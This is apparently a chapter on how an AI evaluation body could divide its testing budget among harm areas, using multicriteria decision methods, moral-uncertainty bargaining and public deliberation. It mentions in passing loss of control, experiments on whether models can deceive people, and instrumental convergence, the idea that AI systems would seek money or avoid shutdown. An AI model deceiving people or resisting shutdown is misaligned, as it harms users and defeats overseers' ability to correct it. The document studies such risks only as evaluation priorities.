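Because automated tests are cheap, evaluators also tend to focus on the harms those tests can measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says cost is one reason evaluators so often test models alone instead of studying people working with them. Studies with people need ethical approval, recruitment and coordination. The coverage that audits find in published evaluations may partly reflect these costs, as well as what evaluators think is important.

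Ranking tests by value per week can make this worse. Suppose the budget is 20 weeks, a one-week automated test is worth 0.5 million euros, and a 20-week human study is worth 8 million. The automated test goes first because it is worth more per week (0.5 million against 0.4 million). That leaves 19 weeks, which is too few for the human study. The staff could spend them on variations of the automated test, but these might add almost nothing.

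*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* suggests sharing platforms between studies, starting with small experiments, and using AI to simulate human users. Simulated users could help evaluators find faults in a study's design, but their behavior is weak evidence about persuasion or discrimination until someone has compared it with that of real people.

Some tests are relevant to several harms. An experiment on whether a model can deceive people might inform work on misinformation, password theft and loss of control. Suppose three separate experiments would take 10 weeks each, and a shared one could answer the same questions in 20. The shared experiment saves 10 weeks whichever harm matters most, so the staff can prefer it without weighing the harms against each other. A testing body that gives each harm area its own budget could easily miss it, because no single team would want to spend all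 20 weeks from its own budget.

### A survey of importance and tractability

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to find out where extra money for research on AI reliability and security would do most good. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas, usually in their own specialities. The experts gave each area two scores from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

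- importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage
- tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score. Cyber evaluations scored 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, so their promise score was 19.13. Access control, which limits who can reach a system and what they can do with it, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was 13.06. By these ratings, the next $10 million would be better spent on cyber evaluations, even though access control was more important.

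The question about extra money is better than asking only which risks are largest. But small changes in the ratings could alter the exact ranking, because some areas had only three or four raters. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second, with an average importance rating of 4.67 from three people. If one of them had given a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to fifth. The ranking also depends on multiplying degrees of agreement, which is as doubtful as multiplying the labels in a risk matrix.

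The definitions also favour some harms over others. Discrimination by one bank would rarely kill 100 people or cost $10 billion. The survey left out research on wider social factors, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness. A testing body therefore can't use the results to decide whether bias deserves less work than cyber misuse.

Funding the areas in ranked order would also lead to the problem Cox describes. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and a funder of all six might pay for some of the same findings more than once. The experts rated each area separately, so their scores don't measure how much the sixth project would add after the other five.

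## Dividing the budget when the weights are disputed

A testing body that chooses its tests as a set still has to decide how much each harm counts, and its staff may never agree on that. Even if one of them cares most about harm people already suffer and another about the worst case, they can agree on how to spend a good part of the budget.

### Comparisons that need no weights

The invented scores from the weighting example show how far staff can get without weights. A higher score means more harm.

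| Harm area | People reached now | Worst plausible outcome | Violation of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Misinformation | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Cyber misuse | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 100 | 40 |

One harm area dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. No choice of weights could then rank it lower. None of the four areas here dominates another. Even cyber misuse, which looks weak, scores higher than loss of control on people reached and higher than the other two areas on the worst outcome.

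Staff might next compare the areas in pairs and count the criteria each one wins:

- Misinformation beats discrimination on people reached and the worst outcome.
- Discrimination beats loss of control on people reached and rights.
- Loss of control beats misinformation on the worst outcome and rights.

The result is a cycle in which each of the three harms beats one of the others and loses to the other. Cyber misuse loses to all three. The French mathematician Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in elections in the eighteenth century, and Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, explain how it gives power to whoever chooses the order of comparisons. If a director first compares misinformation with discrimination and then compares the winner with loss of control, loss of control wins. If the director starts with discrimination and loss of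 control, misinformation wins, and if the director starts with loss of control and misinformation, discrimination wins.

Condorcet's contemporary Borda proposed adding up each candidate's ranks instead. That doesn't help here, because discrimination, misinformation and loss of control each total 7.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Applied to harms, his theorem concerns any rule that takes the ranking under each criterion and produces one overall ranking of three or more harm areas. It might seem reasonable to ask that:

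- the rule works for every possible combination of rankings
- the overall ranking is complete and has no cycles, though it may have ties
- an area that ranks above another under every criterion also ranks above it overall
- the order of two areas depends only on how each criterion orders those two
- no single criterion always decides the result.

No rule can meet all five conditions. Counting criteria breaks the second, and Borda's method breaks the fourth.

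The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted total, which uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But someone then has to say how large a gap in the rights score matches a given gap in the deaths score, and the staff disagree about that. Bouyssou and colleagues reject the conclusion that combining criteria is futile. They also warn against treating criteria exactly like voters, since one criterion may deserve more weight than another, while voters should normally count equally.

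### Outranking and vetoes

Bernard Roy and other researchers have been developing a family of methods called ELECTRE since the 1960s. These methods allow two options to be judged incomparable. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) illustrates an objection to weighted totals with two options scored on four criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. With equal weights, the first wins by 8.125 to 8.1, because its three small advantages make up for one large disadvantage. The second would win if its 7.3 were 7.5.

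In a simplified version for harms, one area outranks another if it passes two tests:

1. The criteria on which it is at least as bad, ignoring small differences, carry enough of the weight.
2. On no criterion is the other area worse by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

The weights work like votes here. They don't say how many points on one criterion make up for a point on another.

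Suppose the three criteria have equal weight, an area needs two of them to outrank another, and staff ignore differences of up to 15 points. A veto threshold of 60 points then removes the cycle, but it leaves only two pairs that can be compared, with misinformation and loss of control both outranking cyber misuse. Misinformation no longer outranks discrimination, for example, because discrimination is 70 points worse on rights.

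With a veto threshold of 75, misinformation outranks all the others, so the staff would have ended up arguing about thresholds instead of weights. Figueira and colleagues say that these settings have no true value and that analysts and decision-makers build them together. They also say that outranking methods suit problems with more than five criteria, that adding an option can change the order of the others, and that the methods don't produce convincing scores. The last point matters most to a testing body, because it can't turn "misinformation outranks cyber misuse" into a number of weeks. Outranking is more useful as a warning that a weighted total may be hiding a large disadvantage.

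### Trying every set of weights

Another approach is to leave the weights open and ask which ones would put each harm area first. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced this as stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, which later papers call stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. A computer repeatedly draws a random set of weights, calculates the totals and records the ranking. Lahdelma and colleagues designed the method for groups whose members don't have to state their preferences. *A multiple criteria decision model* (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 1999) applied it to a real decision of that kind, about how to develop Helsinki's cargo harbour, and described the weights that would typically put each plan first.

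These are the results for the four harm areas if every set of weights is equally likely:

| Harm area | Comes first | Comes last | Average weights when first: people reached, worst outcome, rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 39% | 26% | 0.27, 0.17, 0.57 |
| Loss of control | 31% | 30% | 0.15, 0.62, 0.23 |
| Misinformation | 29% | 6% | 0.61, 0.25, 0.14 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.5% | 38% | 0.40, 0.57, 0.03 |

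The last column, which analysts call the central weights, gives staff something specific to discuss. For example, anyone who wants cyber misuse to come first has to defend giving almost no weight to rights.

Counting only first places can be misleading, though, because it can favour extreme options over good compromises. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) therefore counted every rank in *SMAA-2*, a later version of the method. Misinformation is one such compromise. It comes first less often than discrimination or loss of control, but it hardly ever comes last, and it beats each of the other three harms in more than half of all weightings, although it beats discrimination in only 51%.

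The percentages also depend on treating every set of weights as equally likely. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, point out that analysts usually assume this but that it isn't necessarily true. If the staff agree only that the worst outcome deserves at least as much weight as either of the other criteria, loss of control comes first in 85% of the remaining weightings and discrimination in 2%.

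Whether all weights should be treated as equally likely also depends on where the scales end. If the staff extend the scale for the worst outcome to 100,000 deaths, as in the earlier example, and still treat all weights as equally likely, loss of control comes first in 35% of cases instead of 31%. The tenfold increase in deaths makes little difference because the weights haven't risen to match the longer scale.

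Arcidiacono and colleagues propose working out the probabilities of different weights from comparisons that decision-makers are willing to make. Their method gives more probability to weights close to a set that fits those comparisons. A testing body could start more simply by discarding weights that contradict what everyone accepts. If all the staff would rank misinformation above cyber misuse, they can drop a quarter of the possible weightings.

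Other adjustments build in a value judgement on purpose. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) counts a simulated ranking more heavily if it places disadvantaged groups more fairly near the top. That may be a good choice when an employer ranks people for promotion. In every version, a percentage such as 39% reflects the assumptions about weights as much as the harms themselves, and is not the probability that discrimination is the worst of the four harms.

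### From a ranking to a number of weeks

The staff need to know how quickly the benefit of extra work on each harm falls before they can divide the budget. Discrimination ranks first in 39% of weightings, but that alone doesn't justify giving it 39 weeks.

Suppose the value of the results in each area grows with the square root of the weeks spent there, so that doubling the effort adds 41%. Suppose also that an area's weighted total, *s*, stands for how much its results matter. The staff want to maximise

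*s*<sub>D</sub>√D + *s*<sub>M</sub>√M + *s*<sub>C</sub>√C + *s*<sub>L</sub>√L

with 100 weeks in all. A little more time in an area with *x* weeks adds value at a rate of *s* ÷ (2√*x*). As with euros in a well-divided budget, this rate is the same everywhere at the best split. So √*x* is proportional to *s*, and the number of weeks is proportional to *s*<sup>2</sup>.

Imagine that the staff fall into two camps. The present-harm camp uses weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the worst-case camp uses 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their totals give these plans, in weeks:

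| Harm area | Present-harm plan | Worst-case plan | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 44 | 11 | 11 | 28 |
| Misinformation | 32 | 19 | 19 | 25 |
| Cyber misuse | 11 | 26 | 11 | 19 |
| Loss of control | 12 | 44 | 12 | 28 |
| Total (before rounding) | 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 |

The camps put opposite areas first, but both accept at least 53 of the 100 weeks. Work for those weeks can go ahead while the camps argue over the other 47. Averaging the plans has the same effect as letting each camp allocate half of the disputed weeks.

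Each camp would lose 13% of the value of its ideal plan, by its own measure, if the other camp got everything it wanted. With the average, each loses only about 3%. If the budget is split into four equal parts, the present-harm camp loses 4% and the worst-case camp loses 3%, so lengthy arguments over the exact shares may not be worth the staff's time.

This agreement depends heavily on the square root. If returns fall more slowly, so that doubling the effort adds 74%, each camp wants to concentrate on its favourite area and they agree on only 15 weeks. The figures also depend on where the scales start, as they did when dividing in proportion to the totals. If the staff had started every scale at 50, the plans would overlap by 76 weeks. Before using the calculation, the staff would have to agree that a total of zero means test results in that area would be worth nothing. The overlap is better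 evidence when it holds under several plausible assumptions about both the returns and the zero point.

The same idea works for choosing individual tests. Mild, Liesiö and Salo (2005), in *RPM*, short for robust portfolio modeling, look for every affordable set of projects that no other set dominates. A project's core index is the share of those sets that include it. Suppose a testing body can afford two of these tests, whose benefits simply add up:

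| Test | Benefit for rights | Benefit for the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deception experiment | 6 | 6 |
| Bias test | 5 | 1 |
| Simulated network attack | 1 | 5 |
| Repeat of an old benchmark | 1 | 1 |

Only two pairs are undominated: the deception experiment with the bias test, and the deception experiment with the network attack. The deception experiment therefore has a core index of 100%, the old benchmark 0%, and the other two 50% each. The staff can approve the deception experiment, reject the old benchmark, and debate only whether the bias test or the network attack gets the remaining place.

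Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, recommend sets of projects that do reasonably well across all the weights still under consideration. *Incomplete risk preference information in portfolio decision analysis* reports that organisations have used such models widely, for example to manage infrastructure. Of the methods that leave weights open, this one seems the most useful to a testing body because it produces a list of evaluations to run.

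### Equal shares and minimum shares

Equal shares are easy to explain, and in the example neither camp loses much under them. Their weakness is that they depend entirely on the list of harm areas, so a trivial harm listed as one of four areas would get a quarter of the budget.

A minimum share is a part of the budget reserved for a harm area regardless of its rank. It protects the area if the ranking turns out to be wrong, and it keeps a few people working there who would notice if the harm grew. In the example, a minimum of 10 weeks for each area would change nothing, since both camps already give every area at least 11. A minimum of 20 weeks would increase the time given to cyber misuse and loss of control in the present-harm plan, but would reduce the plan's value by less than 2% by that camp's own measure.

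One sensible way to set each harm's minimum share is to use the lower of the shares in the two plans, because neither camp has to give anything up. However, this allows a camp with extreme views to shrink the agreed part of the budget. If one camp insisted on giving discrimination no time, the minimum for discrimination would fall to zero, and the staff would then need a rule for settling the dispute itself.

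### Bargaining between views

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which one person finds several moral theories plausible and must decide how to act when they disagree. One proposal is to average the values that the theories give to each option, weighting each theory by how plausible it seems. But the theories may have no common unit, and a very demanding theory can outweigh the rest. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human, which could dominate someone's decisions even if they hardly believed it. Similarly, a group within a testing body could win almost the whole budget by declaring the harm it cares most about a million times worse than the others.

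Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which for two camps means choosing the budget that maximises

(first camp's gain)<sup>*p*</sup> × (second camp's gain)<sup>1 − *p*</sup>

where *p* is the first camp's share of support. Each gain is the improvement over what that camp would get if the talks failed, called the disagreement point. Multiplying one camp's values by a million doesn't change the winning budget, so the camps don't need a common unit and can't gain by exaggerating in this way.

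If the two camps have equal support and each expects the other's plan if talks fail, the bargain is about 27 weeks for discrimination, 27 for misinformation, 19 for cyber misuse and 28 for loss of control, which is almost the same as the average. If last year's budget continues when talks fail, and that budget matches the worst-case plan, the worst-case camp would refuse any change because it would lose from it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that for moral theories it is unclear what the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, should be. A real organisation usually has one, such as last year's budget or the director's preference, but it reflects who has power and gives no reason to think the result is fair.

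Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 paper tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one form of averaging. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its plausibility, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a camp with 51% of the delegates can't be sure of imposing its plan, as it could under majority rule.

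Delegates have a good reason to settle before the lottery. If the two camps have equal numbers of delegates, each has an even chance of getting its own ideal plan or the other camp's, so on average it gets 93.5% of the value of its ideal plan. The averaged budget gives each camp about 97% for certain. A testing body would therefore rarely need a lottery to divide weeks of work, but might need one for something it can't divide, such as a single one-week slot with a new model.

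A simpler approach gives each view its own resources. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores bargaining between moral theories that each control a share of a person's resources, in proportion to how plausible the person finds them. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who is 60% confident in a theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours the long-term future, and who might split donations 60 to 40. In a testing body, a camp with 40% of the support would control 40 weeks. It could spend them all on loss of control if the other camp was already doing enough work on discrimination, or lend some this year in return for more next year. But each camp may also hold back, hoping that the other will run the tests they both want. It would help to set aside the 53 agreed weeks first and divide only the rest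 between the camps.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has used shares of this kind for about ten years. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) described how the organisation put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview here combines moral values with beliefs about how to do good. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four that guide its work: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view.

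It argues mainly that these worldviews have no shared scale, so it divides money mostly by how credible each one seems overall. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. It adds that the best opportunities within each worldview run out, and that working in several areas makes it easier to move money when the evidence changes.

Coefficient Giving also sets out the case against diversifying. A charity funder can't go bankrupt the way an investor can, so it has less need to hedge, and if one worldview clearly had far better opportunities, the funder should put its whole budget there. This is a strong objection to diversifying merely for safety, but not to diversifying because of diminishing returns, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the weights.

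The organisation says it has no precise formula for the shares, so a testing body gets little guidance on whether an area should get 15 weeks or 30. The example supports diversification as a general policy more than it supports any particular split.

Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area. A testing body with 100 evaluator-weeks is more like a small donor than a large one, so it might do better to specialise and leave diversification to a group of institutes.

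### Specialisation among institutes

Suppose two institutes have 100 evaluator-weeks each to cover four harm areas, and each must spend 10 weeks preparing for every area it tests. If both cover all four areas, they spend a combined 80 weeks on preparation and have 120 left for testing. If each covers a different two areas and they share the results, preparation takes 40 weeks and leaves 160 for testing. They get a third more testing time without having to decide which harm is worst.

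The saving depends on whether the institutes can share. A government may refuse to pass on details of a cyber-attack, and a developer may give access to only one institute. If only one team tests for loss of control, others may be unable to notice its mistakes. The institutes could use some of the 40 saved weeks to repeat each other's most important tests.

When institutes specialise, a change in one institute's remit also affects the others. When the British government dropped bias from its institute's work, a partner that had relied on those tests would have had to rebuild them or do without. Institutes that divide the work need to agree how much notice to give before dropping an area, perhaps a year. Someone also has to check that every harm area is still assigned to an institute, because each could otherwise reasonably assume that another is covering discrimination.

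### Split categories, thin shares and old shares

Any system of shares rewards people for redrawing the categories. With equal shares, cyber misuse gets 25 weeks. If its team splits it into attacks by criminals and attacks by governments, there are five areas and cyber misuse gets two of the five shares, or 40 weeks. Using squared totals doesn't solve this problem. In the worst-case plan, cyber misuse rises from 26 weeks to 41 if both parts keep the original total, and falls to 15 if each part gets half of it.

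The same problem affects views as well as harms. Newberry and Ord describe someone who has 10% confidence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise welfare, but divides that 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. If this person follows the single most plausible theory, egoism wins, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Nash's solution avoids this problem, since a camp that splits into two identical halves keeps the same combined influence. For harm areas, the staff can fix the share for cyber misuse as a whole before anyone divides it into narrower areas, and require a reason other than budget for adding a new area.

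A share can also be too small to produce anything. Suppose discrimination testing needs at least 15 weeks a year to support a competent team. The worst-case plan gives it 11, and those weeks would be wasted. Even by the worst-case camp's measure, raising the share to 15 weeks loses only 0.2% of the value of its ideal plan, while dropping discrimination testing and moving its weeks elsewhere loses 6%. When a share falls further short of the minimum, the staff could buy tests from another institute or save up the weeks and run one proper study every second year. Saving up suits a bias test on software that rarely changes, but it suits cyber misuse badly because two years is a long time between tests of new models.

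Finally, a share can outlast the reason for it. A team guaranteed 20 weeks will usually find 20 weeks of work, and its members have an interest in keeping the guarantee. Contracts also delay changes to the budget. The European Commission's contract for sociotechnical risks runs until the end of 2028, so the Commission may find it hard to move that money sooner.

With an expiry date, anyone who wants a reserved share to continue has to justify it again. The staff could reserve 15 weeks for discrimination work, write down why, and let the guarantee lapse after two years unless someone renews it with current evidence. The period should be long enough for a team to finish a study, because specialists won't join a programme that may disappear in three months. The written reason should name something that could change, such as the lack of good bias tests from anyone else. If a university then started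 publishing such tests every year, the staff would know to reconsider the 15 weeks.

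## Who sets the priorities and how they can be justified

Someone has to decide whether to renew those 15 weeks. The specialists know the most about the tests, but they should not make the decision alone, because only part of it depends on what they know.

### What specialists can and cannot settle

Specialists can estimate how likely a harm is, how many people it would hurt, and whether ten more weeks of testing would reveal anything new. Evidence can improve these estimates, which may be poor, but no evidence about AI can settle how many wrongful loan refusals are as bad as one death.

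Suppose specialists expect a cyber misuse programme to prevent two deaths, and a discrimination programme of the same length to prevent 600 wrongful refusals. A citizens' panel decides that one death is as bad as 200 refusals. Two deaths then equal 400 refusals, so the time goes to the discrimination programme. If new evidence raises the estimate to four deaths, these equal 800 refusals, so the time goes to the cyber programme, and the panel does not need to meet again. If the specialists had announced only that discrimination came first, outsiders could not have worked out that the new evidence should change the decision.

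Some questions mix facts and values. For example, how accurate a test needs to be depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be, and missing a dangerous model may be much worse than delaying a safe one.

Even on factual questions, a specialist in one field may know little about another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money or avoiding shutdown. The paper suggests that this unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism about AI safety. Scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

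Specialists don't agree on priorities either. In the panel that Saeri and colleagues recruited, the most commonly named concern was weapons and cyberattacks, but only about a quarter of members named it. Nearly as many named each of the next two, power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

### Five candidates for setting the weights

| Who sets the weights | Best argument for | Best argument against |
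|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Voters can remove them, and they can act quickly when a new model appears | They may drop a harm because the results would embarrass them |
| Legislators | They debate in public, and the opposition takes part | A law can take years to pass and years to correct |
| Specialists | They know what each test can find | They may favour their own field, and nobody elected them |
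| Affected groups | They know what the harm is like and notice effects that test scores miss | Well-organised groups have more influence than scattered victims |
| Citizens' panels | Members have time to study the evidence and no career at stake | They are few, voters can't remove them, and they depend on whoever briefs them |

Ministers have already used their power to set priorities. The British government, for example, removed bias from the remit of its AI Security Institute. A testing body can also invite affected groups to help set priorities, but these groups are much easier to find for some harms than for others. It can identify people whom a bank wrongly refused a loan, but losing control of AI could harm everyone, including people not yet born.

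None of the five groups seems fit to set the priorities alone. In one sensible arrangement, legislators would name the harm areas that the body may not drop, and ministers would set the weights in public after hearing from a citizens' panel. Specialists would supply the estimates, and affected groups would help describe each harm and could challenge the result. A National Academies report on risk decisions says that including people without technical training can cause confusion and delay, and that preventing this costs money, but that getting a decision right the first time often costs less overall.

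### How people judge risks

The case for a panel depends partly on whether ordinary people can judge unfamiliar risks. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many features and found that the ratings fell into two main groups. The first, dread, covers risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly distributed. The second, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and loss of control of AI probably would too.

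Some of these features matter morally, such as the lack of choice for people who lived near waste sites. Unfamiliarity doesn't make a death worse, but it can be a good reason to run a test because there is more to learn.

Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks. Their beliefs about which risks kill more people were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. Respondents gave terrorism the third-highest priority for government spending but ranked it 51st for the harm it does. They ranked it second both for unfairness to victims and for the government's duty to protect people.

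Friedman concludes that values explain people's priorities much better than ignorance does. This is consistent with part of the gap between the priorities of the US Environmental Protection Agency's experts and those of the public. People's accuracy in judging risks such as tornadoes and bicycle accidents is less reassuring for AI, because they have decades of news and experience with those risks and nothing similar for loss of control.

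People can also object to the comparison itself. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave each of 228 people one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half the versions, the director could spend $1 million on a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or on other hospital needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. The other versions described a tragic trade-off, in which two boys needed the only available liver.

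Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.51 when the director quickly chose the boy over the money and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. When he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37). In another experiment, with politically active students, taboo proposals such as buying votes outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians, so people don't all agree on which proposals are unacceptable.

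A testing body that openly publishes a careful comparison of discrimination tests with the money they cost may therefore anger people more than one that never admits to making the comparison. But a choice between testing for discrimination and testing for attacks on hospitals has victims on both sides, like the choice between the two boys, and the staff can truthfully present it that way.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Such descriptions can mislead. For example, a government that cut bias tests to save money could claim that it did so to protect hospital patients. Anyone can check this claim if the evaluation body publishes how it allocated its evaluator-weeks.

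### Rankings after study and discussion

First reactions may differ from what people think once they have studied the risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that earlier ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had tested whether the results were valid or repeatable. Their group, based at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this procedure:

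1. Participants read a short summary of each risk, with the same features in every summary, such as deaths per year and how far people can control their exposure.
2. Each participant ranks the risks privately.
3. Each participant says which features matter most. The organisers calculate the ranking that those answers imply, and the participant compares it with the first one.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
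5. Each participant makes a final private ranking, which may differ from the group's.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested this with professional risk managers (*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, 2001), and Willis, DeKay and colleagues tested it with members of the public (*Ecological Risk Ranking*, 2004). *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a trial in China. Agreement in the table is the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order.

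| Participants | Risks | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 risk managers | Health and safety at a fictitious school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 23 lay people in three sessions | Ten hazards in a fictional American county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Five Chinese groups of 8 or 9 people | Ten environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 26 Americans in three groups | Ten homeland security hazards | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

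The risk managers often produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which features mattered most, so a testing body whose staff can't agree on weights may still be able to agree on priorities. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a national survey on homeland security and also found that the method's rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

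Rising agreement could come from learning or from pressure to conform. In the homeland security exercise, people's final rankings were closer to their group's ranking than to their own first ranking. They said that different opinions were welcome in the discussions, but people may not notice when a group is influencing them.

The groups also disagreed about a terrorist nuclear explosion, the risk that most resembles loss of control. One group ranked it first and another ranked it sixth, largely because participants disagreed about how likely it was. More discussion probably won't settle how likely an event is when there are no past cases.

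A testing body would also need more than a ranking of harms. It could ask a panel to divide 100 evaluator-weeks among them, or to say how many refusals are as bad as one death. Whoever writes the summaries for the panel will have great influence, so people with opposing views should check them before the panel reads them.

### What people want done about AI

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the most common fear. Blockchain News reports that 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for their thinking and 52% feared misinformation. Respondents particularly wanted regulation of privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). The invented testing body's four harm areas do not include privacy, child safety, liability or job loss.

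In Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), a survey of 1,519 people, 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. Answers this close together are little help in dividing a budget. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, compared 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, while the rest were close together. GZERO Media (2026) describes an international poll in which loss of human control, job losses and misuse were among the most common fears.

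There is therefore a good case for spending some testing time on misinformation, but these surveys don't show how much. Respondents reported what worries them, and someone who worries about losing a job may want retraining rather than an evaluation.

A minister who appeals to public opinion may also be relying on the views of one part of the public. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, although Travis M. found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. Opinions also change quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

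### Accountability for reasonableness

Health services face the same lack of agreement about values. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a response in a 1997 article on health insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. Their starting point, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, is that people find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles. They called the approach accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out and applies to a Ugandan hospital:

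- **Relevance:** decision-makers rely on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. A testing body could cite recent deaths from hospital attacks, but not the fact that its cyber team is short of work.
- **Publicity:** anyone can read the decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it in the light of new arguments.
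- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold, through public regulation or a voluntary arrangement.

*Public involvement in the priority setting activities* used the conditions to judge a programme for shortening waiting times in Ontario. The programme only partly met the relevance condition. Its panels tried to use scientific evidence and mostly gave similar reasons, but they never stated those reasons explicitly or applied them consistently. The public took no part, so nobody could tell whether patients would have chosen the same reasons. An AI testing body run by conscientious specialists could easily fail in the same way.

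The main objection is that a fair procedure can produce a bad result. Suppose a testing body publishes its reasons and hears every appeal, but spends no time testing for discrimination for ten years. It might meet all four conditions while thousands of people suffer from faults that a test that took little effort would have found. Fair-minded people can all overlook the same problem, and the people most at risk may not know that they can appeal.

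Defenders of fair procedure can argue that when people disagree about what a good result is, a fair process is the best remaining test. This argument is persuasive for a choice between 20 and 25 weeks of discrimination testing. It doesn't justify a budget that is bad on any view, such as one that gives 3 weeks to a trial that needs 8, so the staff should check for such mistakes even when the procedure was fair.

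Health researchers have done little to find out how often fair procedures lead to good results. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations, 12 of which used Daniels and Sabin's framework. Eleven of the 16 judged only the process, and the other five considered its consequences. Daniels and Sabin's four conditions are a good way to make a decision open to challenge, but there is much less evidence that they improve the decision.

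### Publishing priorities without publishing secrets

A testing body can't always publish all its reasons for a decision. A precise account of why it is worried about one kind of attack might help someone carry it out, and developers share details of unreleased models in confidence. But it can publish how many weeks each harm area gets, which exchange rates it used, who chose them and when it will review them, while withholding attack methods and test questions. If a secret finding changed how the testing body divided its weeks, an outside reviewer with security clearance could examine the finding and state publicly whether it justifies the change.

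The body should also record what it didn't test. These entries are invented:

| Test left out | Weeks needed | Reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a widely used hiring tool | 12 | The owner refused access | An employer who uses the tool agrees to help |
| Covert persuasion during an election | 20 | Too few weeks left | A partner institute shares the work |
| Repeat of an old cyber benchmark | 1 | Every leading model passes it | A model update that may have changed the result |

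The hiring tool might be the most harmful system on the list, but without the reasons, a reader might take all three gaps as signs that the risks are small.

Some events should reopen the division before its normal review date:

- a model reaches a result that the staff named in advance as a reason to act
- an incident shows that an estimate was badly wrong
- another institute starts or stops testing for one of the harms
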